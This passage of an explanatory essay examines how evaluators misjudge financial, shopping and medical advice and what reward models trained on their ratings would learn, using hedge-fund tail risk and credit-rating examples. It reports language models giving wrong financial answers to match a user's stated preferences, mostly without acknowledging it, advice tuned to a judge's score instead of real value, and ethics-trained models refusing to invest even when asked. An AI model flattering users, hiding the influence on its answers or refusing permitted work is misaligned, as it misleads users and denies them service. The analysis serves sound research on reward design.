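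This argument applies better to the chatbot's claims than to its recommendations. If a simulator assumed that everyone who bought a yearly gym membership kept using it, training would favour recommending memberships, however honestly the chatbot described them. This blind spot would come from the simulator itself. The shop was easy to simulate because a table listed the relevant facts. A simulator of career or relationship advice would have to predict how people behave over months or years.

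Even an accurate simulator helps only with the consequences it shows. In the study with people, buyers learned whether their own product met the requirement, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. A chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore have lost no approval. *RLHS* includes a related failure, in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer would have found that the $950 dishwasher met the requirement and had no reason to complain.

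The time covered also matters. The researchers prove that if evaluators see N steps of the future, the difference in value between two outcomes that they have not yet seen is at most

γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible benefits in one step, and γ is how much a benefit counts if it comes one step later. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a month's delay reduces a benefit's value by 1%. Up to 88% of the largest possible difference may then still be unseen after a year of hindsight, and up to 30% after ten years. Most of the relevant facts about a television are clear on delivery, but the effects of a pension or a career choice can continue for decades. A single simulated future will also usually miss a loss too rare to appear in most records.

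Developers could use real outcomes instead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) showed that it is feasible to follow up with users, at least for a few weeks. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a health, career or relationship problem and the rest about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

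The researchers could see this only because they had a comparison group. Someone who felt better after following the advice might sincerely have rated it highly, without knowing that a chat about hobbies would probably have helped as much.

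## Investors who prefer the worse financial adviser

Financial advice is hard to judge even with hindsight, because a client can lose money on sound advice or make money on poor advice. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) sets language models a task involving a stock-market fund that returns 9.08% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and a Treasury bond that returns 4.25%, with a standard deviation of 1.98%. If returns are lognormal and vary independently from year to year, the fund does worse than the bond about 42% of the time over one year and 27% over ten years. An adviser who sensibly recommended the fund to a young saver would therefore often look wrong afterwards.

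Researchers can avoid this problem by asking an expert which investments suit a given investor, then checking how closely people's choices match the expert's. A team did this with 64 recruits in a study presented at SIGIR 2025, an information retrieval conference. Each recruit worked from investor profiles and ranked four stocks with the help of an AI adviser based on a language model. The team gave the adviser different personalities, one of them extroverted.

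People's rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.12 when they used the extroverted adviser and at 0.26 when they used an adviser with a different personality. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order as the expert's and 0 no relationship, so the rankings weren't close to the expert's with either adviser. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the other adviser (p = 0.005). They also reported more satisfaction and more emotional trust with the extroverted one.

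The researchers concluded that users seem insensitive to the quality of advice, and may even prefer worse advice. The evidence for insensitivity is stronger than the evidence that they prefer worse advice. With only four stocks to rank, random orderings have a standard deviation of 0.58 on the usual measure of rank correlation. If everyone had ranked the stocks at random, a gap of 0.14 or more between the two advisers would appear about 17% of the time with 64 rankings for each adviser, and about 33% of the time with 32. The extroverted adviser's advice may therefore have been no worse than the other's, but people preferred it even though it was not detectably better.

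A likely reason is that users can easily see a friendly manner in every message, but most lack the knowledge to judge whether a stock suits an investor. If so, this is a case where evaluators like one feature and cannot judge another.

### What a reward model would learn from these ratings

The researchers did not train a reward model on the ratings, so this estimate is an inference. In a sample of this size, a p-value of 0.005 suggests that roughly two people in three would rate the extroverted adviser higher. If developers turned those ratings into preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry model would give the extroverted adviser a reward ln 2, or about 0.69, higher.

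Each unit of optimisation pressure would then double the odds of an extroverted answer. If 20% of the starting model's answers were extroverted, the share would rise to 50% at a pressure of 2 and 89% at a pressure of 5. If the two correlations are accurate, the average match with the expert would fall from 0.23 to 0.14 at a pressure of 5. This change alone could not lower it below 0.12, the figure for a policy that is always extroverted. If the difference in advice was due to chance, training would change the adviser's manner but not its advice.

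The ratings might also give the reward model no reason to prefer good advice. Suppose its score has the form

r = a·E + b·Q

where E is 1 for an extroverted answer and 0 otherwise, Q is the quality of the advice, and a and b are the weights that the reward model learns. If users are insensitive to quality, b is close to zero. Developers could remove the influence of personality by showing users only pairs of answers with the same personality. This would stop the reward model from learning to favour extroversion, but b would still be close to zero, so the policy would have no incentive to improve its advice. For that, the labels would have to come from someone who can tell which stocks are suitable.

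The effect on a reward model also depends on what people liked about the adviser. If they liked the friendly tone, the model might learn to reward friendliness and do little damage, but if they liked hearing enthusiasm about the stocks, it might learn to reward overselling. A single rating of the adviser does not distinguish between these reasons.

### Human advisers and their clients' mistakes

Investors had trouble judging financial advisers long before chatbots existed. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors pose as clients with different portfolios and visit financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for the adviser, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others held stock in the client's employer or index funds with very low fees, which went against the adviser's interests.

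Schoar (2015), one of the researchers, later described the audit in plainer terms in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, for an event in the US Congress. Professional mystery shoppers made more than 250 visits in the Boston area and asked how to invest their retirement savings. In half of the visits they expressed mistaken beliefs about financial markets. Other shoppers started with what the researchers considered a textbook portfolio of diversified, cheap index funds.

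On average, the advisers did not correct the mistakes, and they seemed to exaggerate those that made it easier to sell expensive products. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and pushed strongly for actively managed funds, which charge more, in 50%. When they mentioned fees at all, they usually played them down.

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers pushed clients towards expensive funds even when the clients already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. The advisers' pay explains this better than a wish for approval, because an adviser who wanted only to please would have praised that portfolio as well as the mistaken ones. Still, many advisers earned fees only if the client agreed to buy, so bad advice would have been less profitable if clients could recognise it.

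Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. But the researchers did not assign the advisers' registrations, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses each kind.

Telling clients more about an adviser's incentives does not seem to be enough. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they were paid, but Schoar says this had no noticeable effect because an adviser can obscure the fee structure with other information. Clients who receive the relevant facts may still be unable to use them, much like the people who missed errors in machine-written summaries even with unlimited time.

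Schoar recommends higher fiduciary standards, but adds that regulators should use them to judge whether advice was sound when the adviser gave it, not whether the market later fell. The same applies to training an AI adviser. A reward based on one client's profit or loss would mostly measure luck, so distinguishing good advice from luck would require a large number of outcomes.

### Preferences that change the answer

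A good adviser needs to know what the client wants. In the experiment with 64 recruits, the AI adviser had little effect when it had not accurately identified the investor's preferences, and could even steer the investor towards unsuitable stocks. But preferences can also influence answers that should not depend on them.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on questions about companies' finances. In the first test, the user rejected the model's answer, whether or not it was right, and asked it to try again. In the second, the user also suggested a wrong answer. In the third, the researchers gave the model made-up information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer. The table shows accuracy for four of the models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company documents.

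| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User suggests a wrong answer | Prompt describes conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |

Most models remained fairly accurate under open disagreement, but the preferences sharply reduced accuracy in all eight. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% when the researchers added neutral information instead, so the length of the extra text did not cause the drop.

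The pattern was less uniform on Finance Agent, a harder benchmark in which models use tools to find information in company filings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% without conflicting preferences and 66% with them, but a wrong suggestion from the user cut its accuracy to 44%. Conflicting preferences cut Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy from 50% to 12%.

According to an AI judge, between 52% and 85% of the wrong answers on FinanceBench did not acknowledge that the preferences had influenced them, so users would often have had no warning. When a tool supplied the preferences by retrieving stored information about the user, GPT-5.2 kept more of its accuracy (79%), but 90% of its remaining errors did not acknowledge the influence.

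Zhao and colleagues studied how finished models behave and did not test whether human feedback caused the behaviour. But ratings could plausibly encourage it. An investor who already likes a company has a reason to welcome a figure that makes it look good and, without an acknowledgement, no reason to suspect the figure.

Using another language model to filter out the biasing information before it reached the main model raised accuracy on FinanceBench from 24–55% to 58–71%, still below the original 79–89%. Training a model on examples with misleading preferences did not make it robust.

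Filtering would be harder for real advice, because the filter could not remove everything about the user. An adviser should consider that a user needs the money in two years when recommending an investment, but should describe last year's revenue the same way whether or not the user admires the company's management. A user may give both kinds of information in one sentence.

### Clear descriptions and well-written advice

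Developers can also reward a quality that evaluators can judge, such as clarity. *Human Preference Alignment in Financial Advice* (2025) describes a project that collected people's ratings of the clarity of real financial product descriptions and created 25,000 synthetic variations. The researchers then used a clarity classifier both to give a model feedback as it wrote and to serve as the reward model in training similar to RLHF. The style of the text and the type of consumer both affected clarity, and using the preference signals made descriptions significantly easier to understand.

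This is a worthwhile goal, since unclear descriptions can harm consumers and break the rules that govern financial advice. But a clearly described product can still be unsuitable, and leaving out a complicated exit fee might even make the description clearer. If clarity is the only reward, nothing discourages the omission. The project's results show better comprehension, which can help people choose suitable products only if the descriptions contain what they need to know. The results do not show that any descriptions left out such information.

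In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) checked whether advice that looks good is also useful. The researchers, who work at the financial software company Intuit, trained a language model to advise businesses on raising gross profit. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, provided the reward by giving the advice one point for each of ten qualities, including citing a specific number, naming a supplier or product, estimating the benefit and acknowledging the main risk. Advice that the judge considered seriously harmful scored zero.

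The researchers then audited the advice without using the judge. Another language model matched the recommendations to a list of 60 business actions, and the researchers excluded any that fit none of them. They used records of real businesses to estimate each action's effect on gross profit growth the following year, compared with other actions and adjusting for differences between the businesses. They scored each recommendation by the average effect of its action among businesses that were about equally likely to take it.

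| System | Judge's score (out of 10) | Estimated gain in profit growth | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on the judge's scores | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before this training | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

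Before training, the Qwen model received the lowest scores from the judge but gave better advice than any of the commercial models by the audit's estimate. Claude Opus 4.5, which served as the judge, ranked third as an adviser by its own scores and last in the audit. Without the trained model, the rank correlation between the two evaluations is −0.3. Five systems are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a business choosing among them would have learned little from the judge's scores about which one gave the most profitable advice.

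One might expect training on such a judge to make the advice worse, but the trained model came first on both measures. Its estimated gain rose by 34%, and its advice was less often harmful. The training method suggests an explanation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to the same request, 12 in this case, and compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the others':

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R₁₂) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R₁₂)

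Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely, so the judge needs to recognize the better answers one model gives about the same business, but doesn't need to rank different companies' models. Differences in writing style may dominate the judge's comparison of different models. These differences are probably smaller among one model's answers about the same business, so more of the difference in score may come from the advice itself. Shapira and colleagues' result about sycophancy also concerns differences among one model's own answers.

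Ben Shoham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the rule against harmful advice may also have helped. Their audit also has limits. Businesses that took an action may have differed from the others in ways the records do not capture, and two recommendations classed as the same action can differ greatly in quality. Nobody followed the new advice, so the figures are estimates of what it might have achieved. The comparison is still useful because it checks the judge's scores against something other than another opinion of the same text.

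### Advice that is too cautious

The examples so far might suggest that training makes financial advisers too eager to please or to sell, but it can also make them too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues measured the attitudes to risk of 50 language models by asking about them directly and by having the models make investment choices. In one task, a model could bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet has an expected gain of

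0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155

or about 16 cents. Some models always bet everything, while others bet little or nothing. Models with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to take fewer risks.

To test whether ethical training was a cause, the researchers fine-tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, with only 178 examples in the full set. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Some of the trained models refused to invest at all, and the caution persisted even when the prompt told them to be more risk-loving. Such a model may therefore fail to give clients the adventurous portfolio they ask for.

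The change was largest in Mistral 7B, a model that started with few ethical constraints. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that most of the model's answers were risk-neutral before the training, and that after training on all three qualities it described itself as risk-averse in 98% of them.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no right or wrong attitude to risk. Someone who will need the money next year has good reason to avoid shares, but caution costs much more for someone saving for retirement. With the returns in their investment task, and under the same assumptions as before, $10,000 left for 30 years would grow to a median of about $91,000 in the fund and $35,000 in the bond. Recommending bonds to everyone therefore serves long-term savers badly, even though it suits cautious clients.

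Forecasts provide a clearer test because they can be judged right or wrong regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. The researchers had versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict how much the companies would invest. The original model's average investment score was 0.124. Training for harmlessness alone lowered the average to 0.050, and training for all three qualities lowered it to 0.001, which means almost no expected change in investment. Moderate training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but too much made the model consistently underestimate companies' investment plans.

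Each training example was reasonable on its own. In one, a user asks how to make a dangerous bomb and the assistant declines to help. The model seems to have learned a general caution from such examples and applied it to investments, where refusing to act also has downsides.

The results show that a training signal chosen for one purpose can change behaviour in another area. They don't show that evaluators prefer overly cautious financial advice, because the researchers trained the models directly on example answers, without a reward model or preference pairs. A reward model that strongly favours caution in sensitive conversations could plausibly also make financial advice too cautious. Users' later ratings might not correct this, because account statements show losses but not the gains that clients missed by following cautious advice.

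## Fund records and credit ratings that hide rare losses

Investors who choose a fund instead of an adviser can at least look at its past returns, and bond buyers can look at a credit rating. The judgements of these evaluators do not train a reward model, but they are a useful comparison because economists have worked out precisely what happens when evaluators see results without the risk behind them. While a shopper finds out about a bad television when it arrives, a hidden tail risk, meaning a rare and large loss that does not show in the record an evaluator sees, can go unnoticed for decades.

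### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and many report their gains and losses but not what they own. Managers typically charge up to 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark such as the interest on government bonds.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary, unskilled fund manager called Oz, who has $100 million of investors' money. Oz sells 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if a certain event happens during the year. The event has a 10% chance of happening, so each contract sells for $100,000. The sales bring the fund to about $111 million, enough to pay every buyer if the event happens, and Oz puts it all in government bonds. The choice of event hardly matters. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), a newspaper version of the story, gives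 a severe hurricane in Florida as an example.

If the event doesn't happen, Oz owes nothing and the fund has beaten its benchmark by 11.1%. If it does happen, the buyers take everything except the year's interest, and by selling a few more contracts Oz could lose that as well. In simplified form, the fund gains 11.1% over its benchmark with probability 0.9 and loses everything otherwise, so its expected value relative to the benchmark is

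0.9 × 1.111 + 0.1 × 0 = 1

The expected excess return is therefore zero. Yet 59% of such funds (0.9⁵) go five years without a loss. Oz can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over those five years.

The method works for any target. Suppose a manager with w dollars wants to multiply the fund by x, relative to the benchmark, and sells contracts at a price of v per dollar of payout. The fund can cover q dollars of payouts if

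w + v·q = q, so q = w / (1 − v)

Choosing an event with v = 1 − 1/x gives q = x·w. At a fair price, the manager reaches the target with probability 1/x and loses everything otherwise. By repeating this, an unskilled manager can match any series of excess returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T with a probability of at least

1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

without knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. The table shows the chance that the imitation lasts.

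| Excess return each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A faked track record lasts longer when the returns it shows are modest. More frequent reports don't make the fake easier to detect, because the manager can replace one yearly gamble with many small daily ones and have the same chance of surviving the year.

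Investors suffer the same loss whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in such a strategy. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) cites a 2012 study by Jiang and Kelly that found a significant number of hedge funds were exposed to tail risk. Exposure alone does not show that anyone meant to deceive.

### What a reward model would learn from yearly records

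Suppose developers trained a policy to propose investment strategies, using evaluators who compare pairs of one-year fund records. In each pair, one fund follows Oz's strategy and the other earns exactly the benchmark. Both have the same expected return, but Oz's fund earns more in nine years out of ten. If evaluators prefer the higher return, the reward for Oz's strategy under the Bradley–Terry model is higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 20% of the starting model's proposals followed Oz's strategy, that share would rise to 69% at an optimisation pressure of 1 and 95% at a pressure of 2.

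The labels would be just as lopsided if the other fund's manager had real skill and beat the benchmark by 5% every year. That fund would be a much better investment, but it would still lose nine out of ten comparisons.

These evaluators do see the crashes, in one pair out of ten. But a preference pair records only which fund did better, not by how much, so losing everything counts the same as falling slightly behind. A fund that fakes an excess return of α beats the benchmark with probability 1/(1 + α), which makes the reward gap

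ln(1/α)

The gap is 4.6 for an excess return of 1%, twice as large as for 11.1%. The reward model favours the strategy more strongly as the disaster becomes rarer, even though the expected excess return is always zero.

Longer records help to some extent. Over five years, Oz's fund comes out ahead 59% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.37. Over seven years, it comes out ahead less than half the time, so the gap turns negative. But if the yearly chance of a crash were 1% instead of 10%, the record would have to cover 69 years for that to happen.

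That calculation also depends on failed funds staying in the data. Foster and Young point out that Oz could close the fund after a crash and start another under a new name. If evaluators compare only funds that still exist, Oz's strategy wins every comparison. Fitting the reward model to those labels then pushes the two scores ever further apart, with no upper limit on the gap.

### Deferred bonuses, clawbacks and deposits

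In a later version of their paper, Foster and Young examine the usual proposals for making managers share the losses. One is a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous best value. Oz would still collect a bonus every year until the crash, because the fund keeps reaching new highs until then.

Another proposal is to defer the bonus. Suppose a fund starts with $100 million, fakes a 10% excess return on top of safe interest of 5%, and pays the 20% bonus only after ten years. It has a 39% chance of lasting that long, and the bonus is then $43.3 million, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. Foster and Young give the expected bonus as $43.3 million because their calculation leaves out the chance of a crash.

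Their conclusion still holds after the correction. With the 2% management fee included, the manager can expect to earn about $41 million over the ten years, compared with about $42 million if the fund paid the bonus annually. Deferred bonuses stay in the fund and grow, which makes up for most of the risk of never receiving them. Deferral discourages impatient managers, and cautious ones may dislike the gamble. But a cautious manager could run several funds with independent gambles and earn close to the average.

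A clawback, which makes managers return earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect. It recovers money only if the fund crashes before the period ends, and at worst it leaves the manager with no bonus. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also does little. The gambles are fair, so an unskilled manager expects to break even on that investment and still collects fees on other investors' money.

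A deposit that the manager forfeits after a loss looks more promising, because the manager can then end up worse off than at the start. Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, explain the difficulty with an example. A skilled manager earns 5% for certain. An imitator earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and loses everything otherwise. Each manages w dollars, keeps a share λ of the final amount and puts down a deposit C. Their expected profits are

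skilled manager: 1.05·λw − 0.05·C

imitator: λw − (1 − 1/1.05)·C

The skilled manager always gets the deposit back but could have earned 5% by investing it. The imitator gives up nothing by leaving the money idle but may forfeit it. The imitator's profit is exactly the skilled manager's divided by 1.05, so both reach zero at the same deposit, 21 times λw, and any deposit that keeps the imitator out also keeps out the skilled manager.

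*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

The fund's positions show the possible loss before it happens. Oz's returns look like a skilled manager's, but a list of what the fund owns and owes would include 111 contracts that will each cost the fund $1 million if the event occurs. In *The Not-So-Real-McCoy*, Foster and Young (2008) argue that far greater transparency is the only solution.

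Even when a fund discloses its trades, its manager can build the same gamble from several ordinary-looking ones. Foster and Young concede that it is extremely hard to design a measure of risk that managers cannot evade in this way. Investors may therefore see the trades and still be unable to judge the potential loss.

### Contracts that might work

Other economists have replied that better contracts can deter hidden tail risk, though each reply changes one of Foster and Young's assumptions. In *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2018) make managers compete. The investor pools the managers' deposits and redistributes them by relative performance, so on average the worse managers' deposits compensate the better managers for the returns they gave up.

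The payments between managers have to be proportional to returns, so that a total loss counts at its full size. A preference label would count it as a single defeat. The scheme also requires that no fund can more than double in one period, since one deposit could not then cover the difference. Lagziel and Lehrer consider this a weak restriction because the investor can shorten the period. They mean to show what is possible and stop short of recommending the scheme, because large deposits have costs of their own.

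Steven Kou argued in a talk (Kou, 2015) that a different combination of terms can let investors separate skilled from unskilled managers: the manager's own money covers losses first, and investors can withdraw as soon as returns fall to a set level. Foster and Young's investors lack this right to withdraw. The right helps only if losses arrive gradually enough for investors to act, and a contract like Oz's can wipe out a fund in a day.

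Makarov and Plantin ask how to stop managers from gambling, which Foster and Young treat as a separate problem from keeping unskilled managers out. In their model, a manager can secretly choose any pattern of gains and losses, and the best way to look skilled is to sell insurance against disasters and add noise to disguise it. Their contract ties the timing of the manager's pay to the fund's cumulative performance. This deters gambling because a lucky streak improves a manager's reputation only temporarily, while skill shows in the long run. They also find that high-water marks can prevent gambling if investors leave their money in place, but generally not if they move it to funds with good results.

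### Safe bonds made from risky ones

Credit ratings raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pools to investors. Rating agencies gave many of these claims the top rating, AAA. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) start with an example of two bonds to explain how claims on risky loans could look so safe.

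Two bonds each pay $1 with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. A bank puts both in a pool and sells two claims on it, each promising $1. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays unless both bonds fail. If the failures are independent, the senior claim fails with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which makes it look ten times safer than either bond. The junior claim fails with a probability of 19%.

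If the bank adds a third bond and divides the pool into three claims, the most senior claim is even safer, with a 0.1% chance of failing, and the middle claim has only a 2.8% chance. The bank can also pool two junior claims from separate two-bond pools and divide them again. Each of those junior claims has a 19% chance of failing, but the new senior claim has only a 3.6% chance.

All these figures depend on whether the bonds fail together. If p is each bond's chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between failures, then

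P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09·ρ

A correlation of 0.1 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 1.9%, a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%, and perfect correlation raises it to 10%, the same as a single bond's. An evaluator who rated each bond correctly could therefore still badly misjudge the senior claim. Rating agencies had long assessed companies one at a time, which did not require them to estimate correlations.

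Coval and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in a simulation with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. They assumed each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and the correlation within a pool was 20%. They divided each pool into junior, middle and senior claims, then combined the middle claims from all 40 pools and divided those again. The table gives broad ratings, from AAA down to C, for two claims that both started at AAA.

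| Change in assumptions | Senior claim on a bond pool | Middle claim on the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 40% | A | B |
| Correlation 60% | BBB | C |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Default probability 10% | A | Below the scale |

The ordinary senior claim lost very little of its expected value even when the chance of default doubled to 10%, but the repackaged claim lost half. Many securities based on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had this repackaged structure. Banks often pooled mortgages from similar places and years, so the borrowers in a pool were more likely to default together.

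The agencies' data came mostly from good years. In March 2007 the rating agency Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising, as they had for 50 years, and would break down completely if they fell by 1–2% for an extended period. After prices fell, 27 of 30 groups of claims that Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007 went from AAA to "junk".

Coval and colleagues suggest that agencies should allow for uncertainty in their own estimates. In the two-bond example, suppose the true default rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and the bonds fail independently once that rate is known. The average rate is still 10%, but the chance that both bonds fail rises from 1% to 1.25%. With ten bonds, the chance that all of them fail becomes about 29 times higher. Uncertainty about the default rate acts like correlation because a mistake in the estimated rate affects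 every bond in the pool.

Ignorance was only one cause. Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities, and some analysts knew the ratings were poor. US regulators found a message in which one analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A blind spot so explains the investors' mistake better than it explains the agencies' conduct.

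### Equal ratings, unequal harm

Even a rating with the right default probability can leave out the conditions in which a bond would default. Suppose one bond fails if a particular hurricane strikes and another fails only in a severe economic crisis, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A rating based on the chance of default would be the same for both, but the second bond's failure would probably do more harm. For an investor with $100, losing $10 after a hurricane is a loss of a tenth of their wealth. If a crisis has already reduced that wealth to $50, the same $10 is a fifth of it, and the investor may also have lost their job.

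Investors also can't protect themselves by buying many different crisis bonds. Someone with 100 hurricane bonds, each tied to an unrelated disaster, loses about one a year, while someone with 100 crisis bonds usually loses none but has a 1% chance each year of losing them all.

A ten-year record of the hurricane bonds will almost certainly include some failures, from which an evaluator can estimate the risk, but the crisis bonds' record has a 90% chance of showing none. Although both records cover 1,000 bond-years, the crisis bonds' record contains only ten independent observations, one for each year.

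In a large, varied pool of debt, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so only a general downturn can cause losses large enough to reach the senior claims. Coval and colleagues compare these claims to a financial contract that pays $1 unless the stock market ends below a set level.

Researchers dispute whether investors overlooked this. Coval and colleagues argue that senior claims paid far too little extra interest for the risk, and that investors could have earned more by selling insurance against a stock-market fall directly. Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang challenged this in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012. Their model also allowed for sudden trouble at individual companies, which mainly hurts junior claims. With this addition, the model matched pre-crisis prices for all the claims they studied, including the senior ones, which suggests that investors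 had charged about the right amount for the risk.

Both sides tested their arguments on pools of corporate debt, so neither result settles whether investors mispriced subprime mortgages. The dispute is also about prices, not ratings. If investors priced the crisis risk correctly, they must have learned about it from something other than the rating.

### Training that weights the worst outcomes

Financial economists often measure risk by averaging only the worst outcomes. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to preference learning in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. In the method they build on, a policy's answers compete with an opponent's, and training maximises the average probability that evaluators would prefer the policy's answers. Their version replaces this average with a measure that gives more weight to the comparisons in which the policy does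 badly.

One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the worst end. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of beating each rival, while another always beats 60% of rivals and always loses to the rest. Both win 60% of their comparisons overall, but against the quarter of rivals each does worst against, the first still wins 60% of the time and the second never wins.

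Horwitz and colleagues trained language models on a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and harm. They counted a win only if an AI judge preferred the model's answer and a separate model scored it safer than the opponent's. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, their best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same method trained for average performance. They found no loss in average performance.

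The improvement is less certain than it appears from those figures. The test used only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen, and the results varied by roughly 10 points. On prompts involving the most severe harms, the same model won 60.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for ordinary training, but three other risk-sensitive versions of the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

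The training data also included bad outcomes and recorded how severe each harm was. But the method measures risk in win rates, which do not show the size of a defeat. If developers applied CVaR to yearly wins and losses in the fund example, with crashes included, Oz's fund would win 20% of comparisons in its worst 12.5% of years, while the safe fund would win none in its own worst 12.5%. The risk-sensitive measure would therefore still favour Oz's fund.

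Developers could apply CVaR to the returns themselves. Over the worst 12.5% of years, Oz's fund has an average excess return of about −78%, compared with zero for the safe fund, so developers using CVaR would correctly reject Oz's fund. But this works only if the data include a crash. In a record of five years without one, Oz's worst result is a gain of 11.1%, and even a measure based only on the worst year would rank his fund above the safe one.

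## Reward models trained on wrongly labelled medical and financial advice

Sometimes nobody can see the risk of a crash in a fund's record, but a doctor can often recognise bad medical advice at once. Most people who rate chatbots are not doctors, so they may prefer harmful advice without realising it.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) asked 300 non-experts to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and an AI model had generated the others, which physicians had classed as high or low in accuracy. On average, participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' answers on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, though the differences were not statistically significant. The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures.

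This doesn't show that people prefer inaccurate advice, since only the accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors'. Evaluators who could not tell the two kinds of AI answer apart would choose each half the time, so the reward gap between them would be zero. As with the investors who could not judge their advisers, training would neither improve the advice nor favour bad advice.

Lay people did better in a newer survey. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 AI-written answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, 75% of participants judged an accurate answer to be accurate, and 23% judged an inaccurate one to be accurate. If people with these error rates compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, judging each independently and guessing when their verdicts matched, they would prefer the inaccurate answer about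 24% of the time. However, the researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, and some of the errors may have been easy to spot.

Differences between good models are harder for lay people to see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three leading chatbots' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three chatbots about equally well.

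Clinicians' preferences are a better guide, but they often don't show which answer is safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers and rated each for harmlessness and accuracy. The preferred answer had the lower harmlessness rating in 4.0% of comparisons and the same rating in another 42%. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they rated less safe about 7% of the time. These figures exclude any harm the clinicians failed to recognise, because the same person chose the answer and rated both.

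### Reversed labels in a single field

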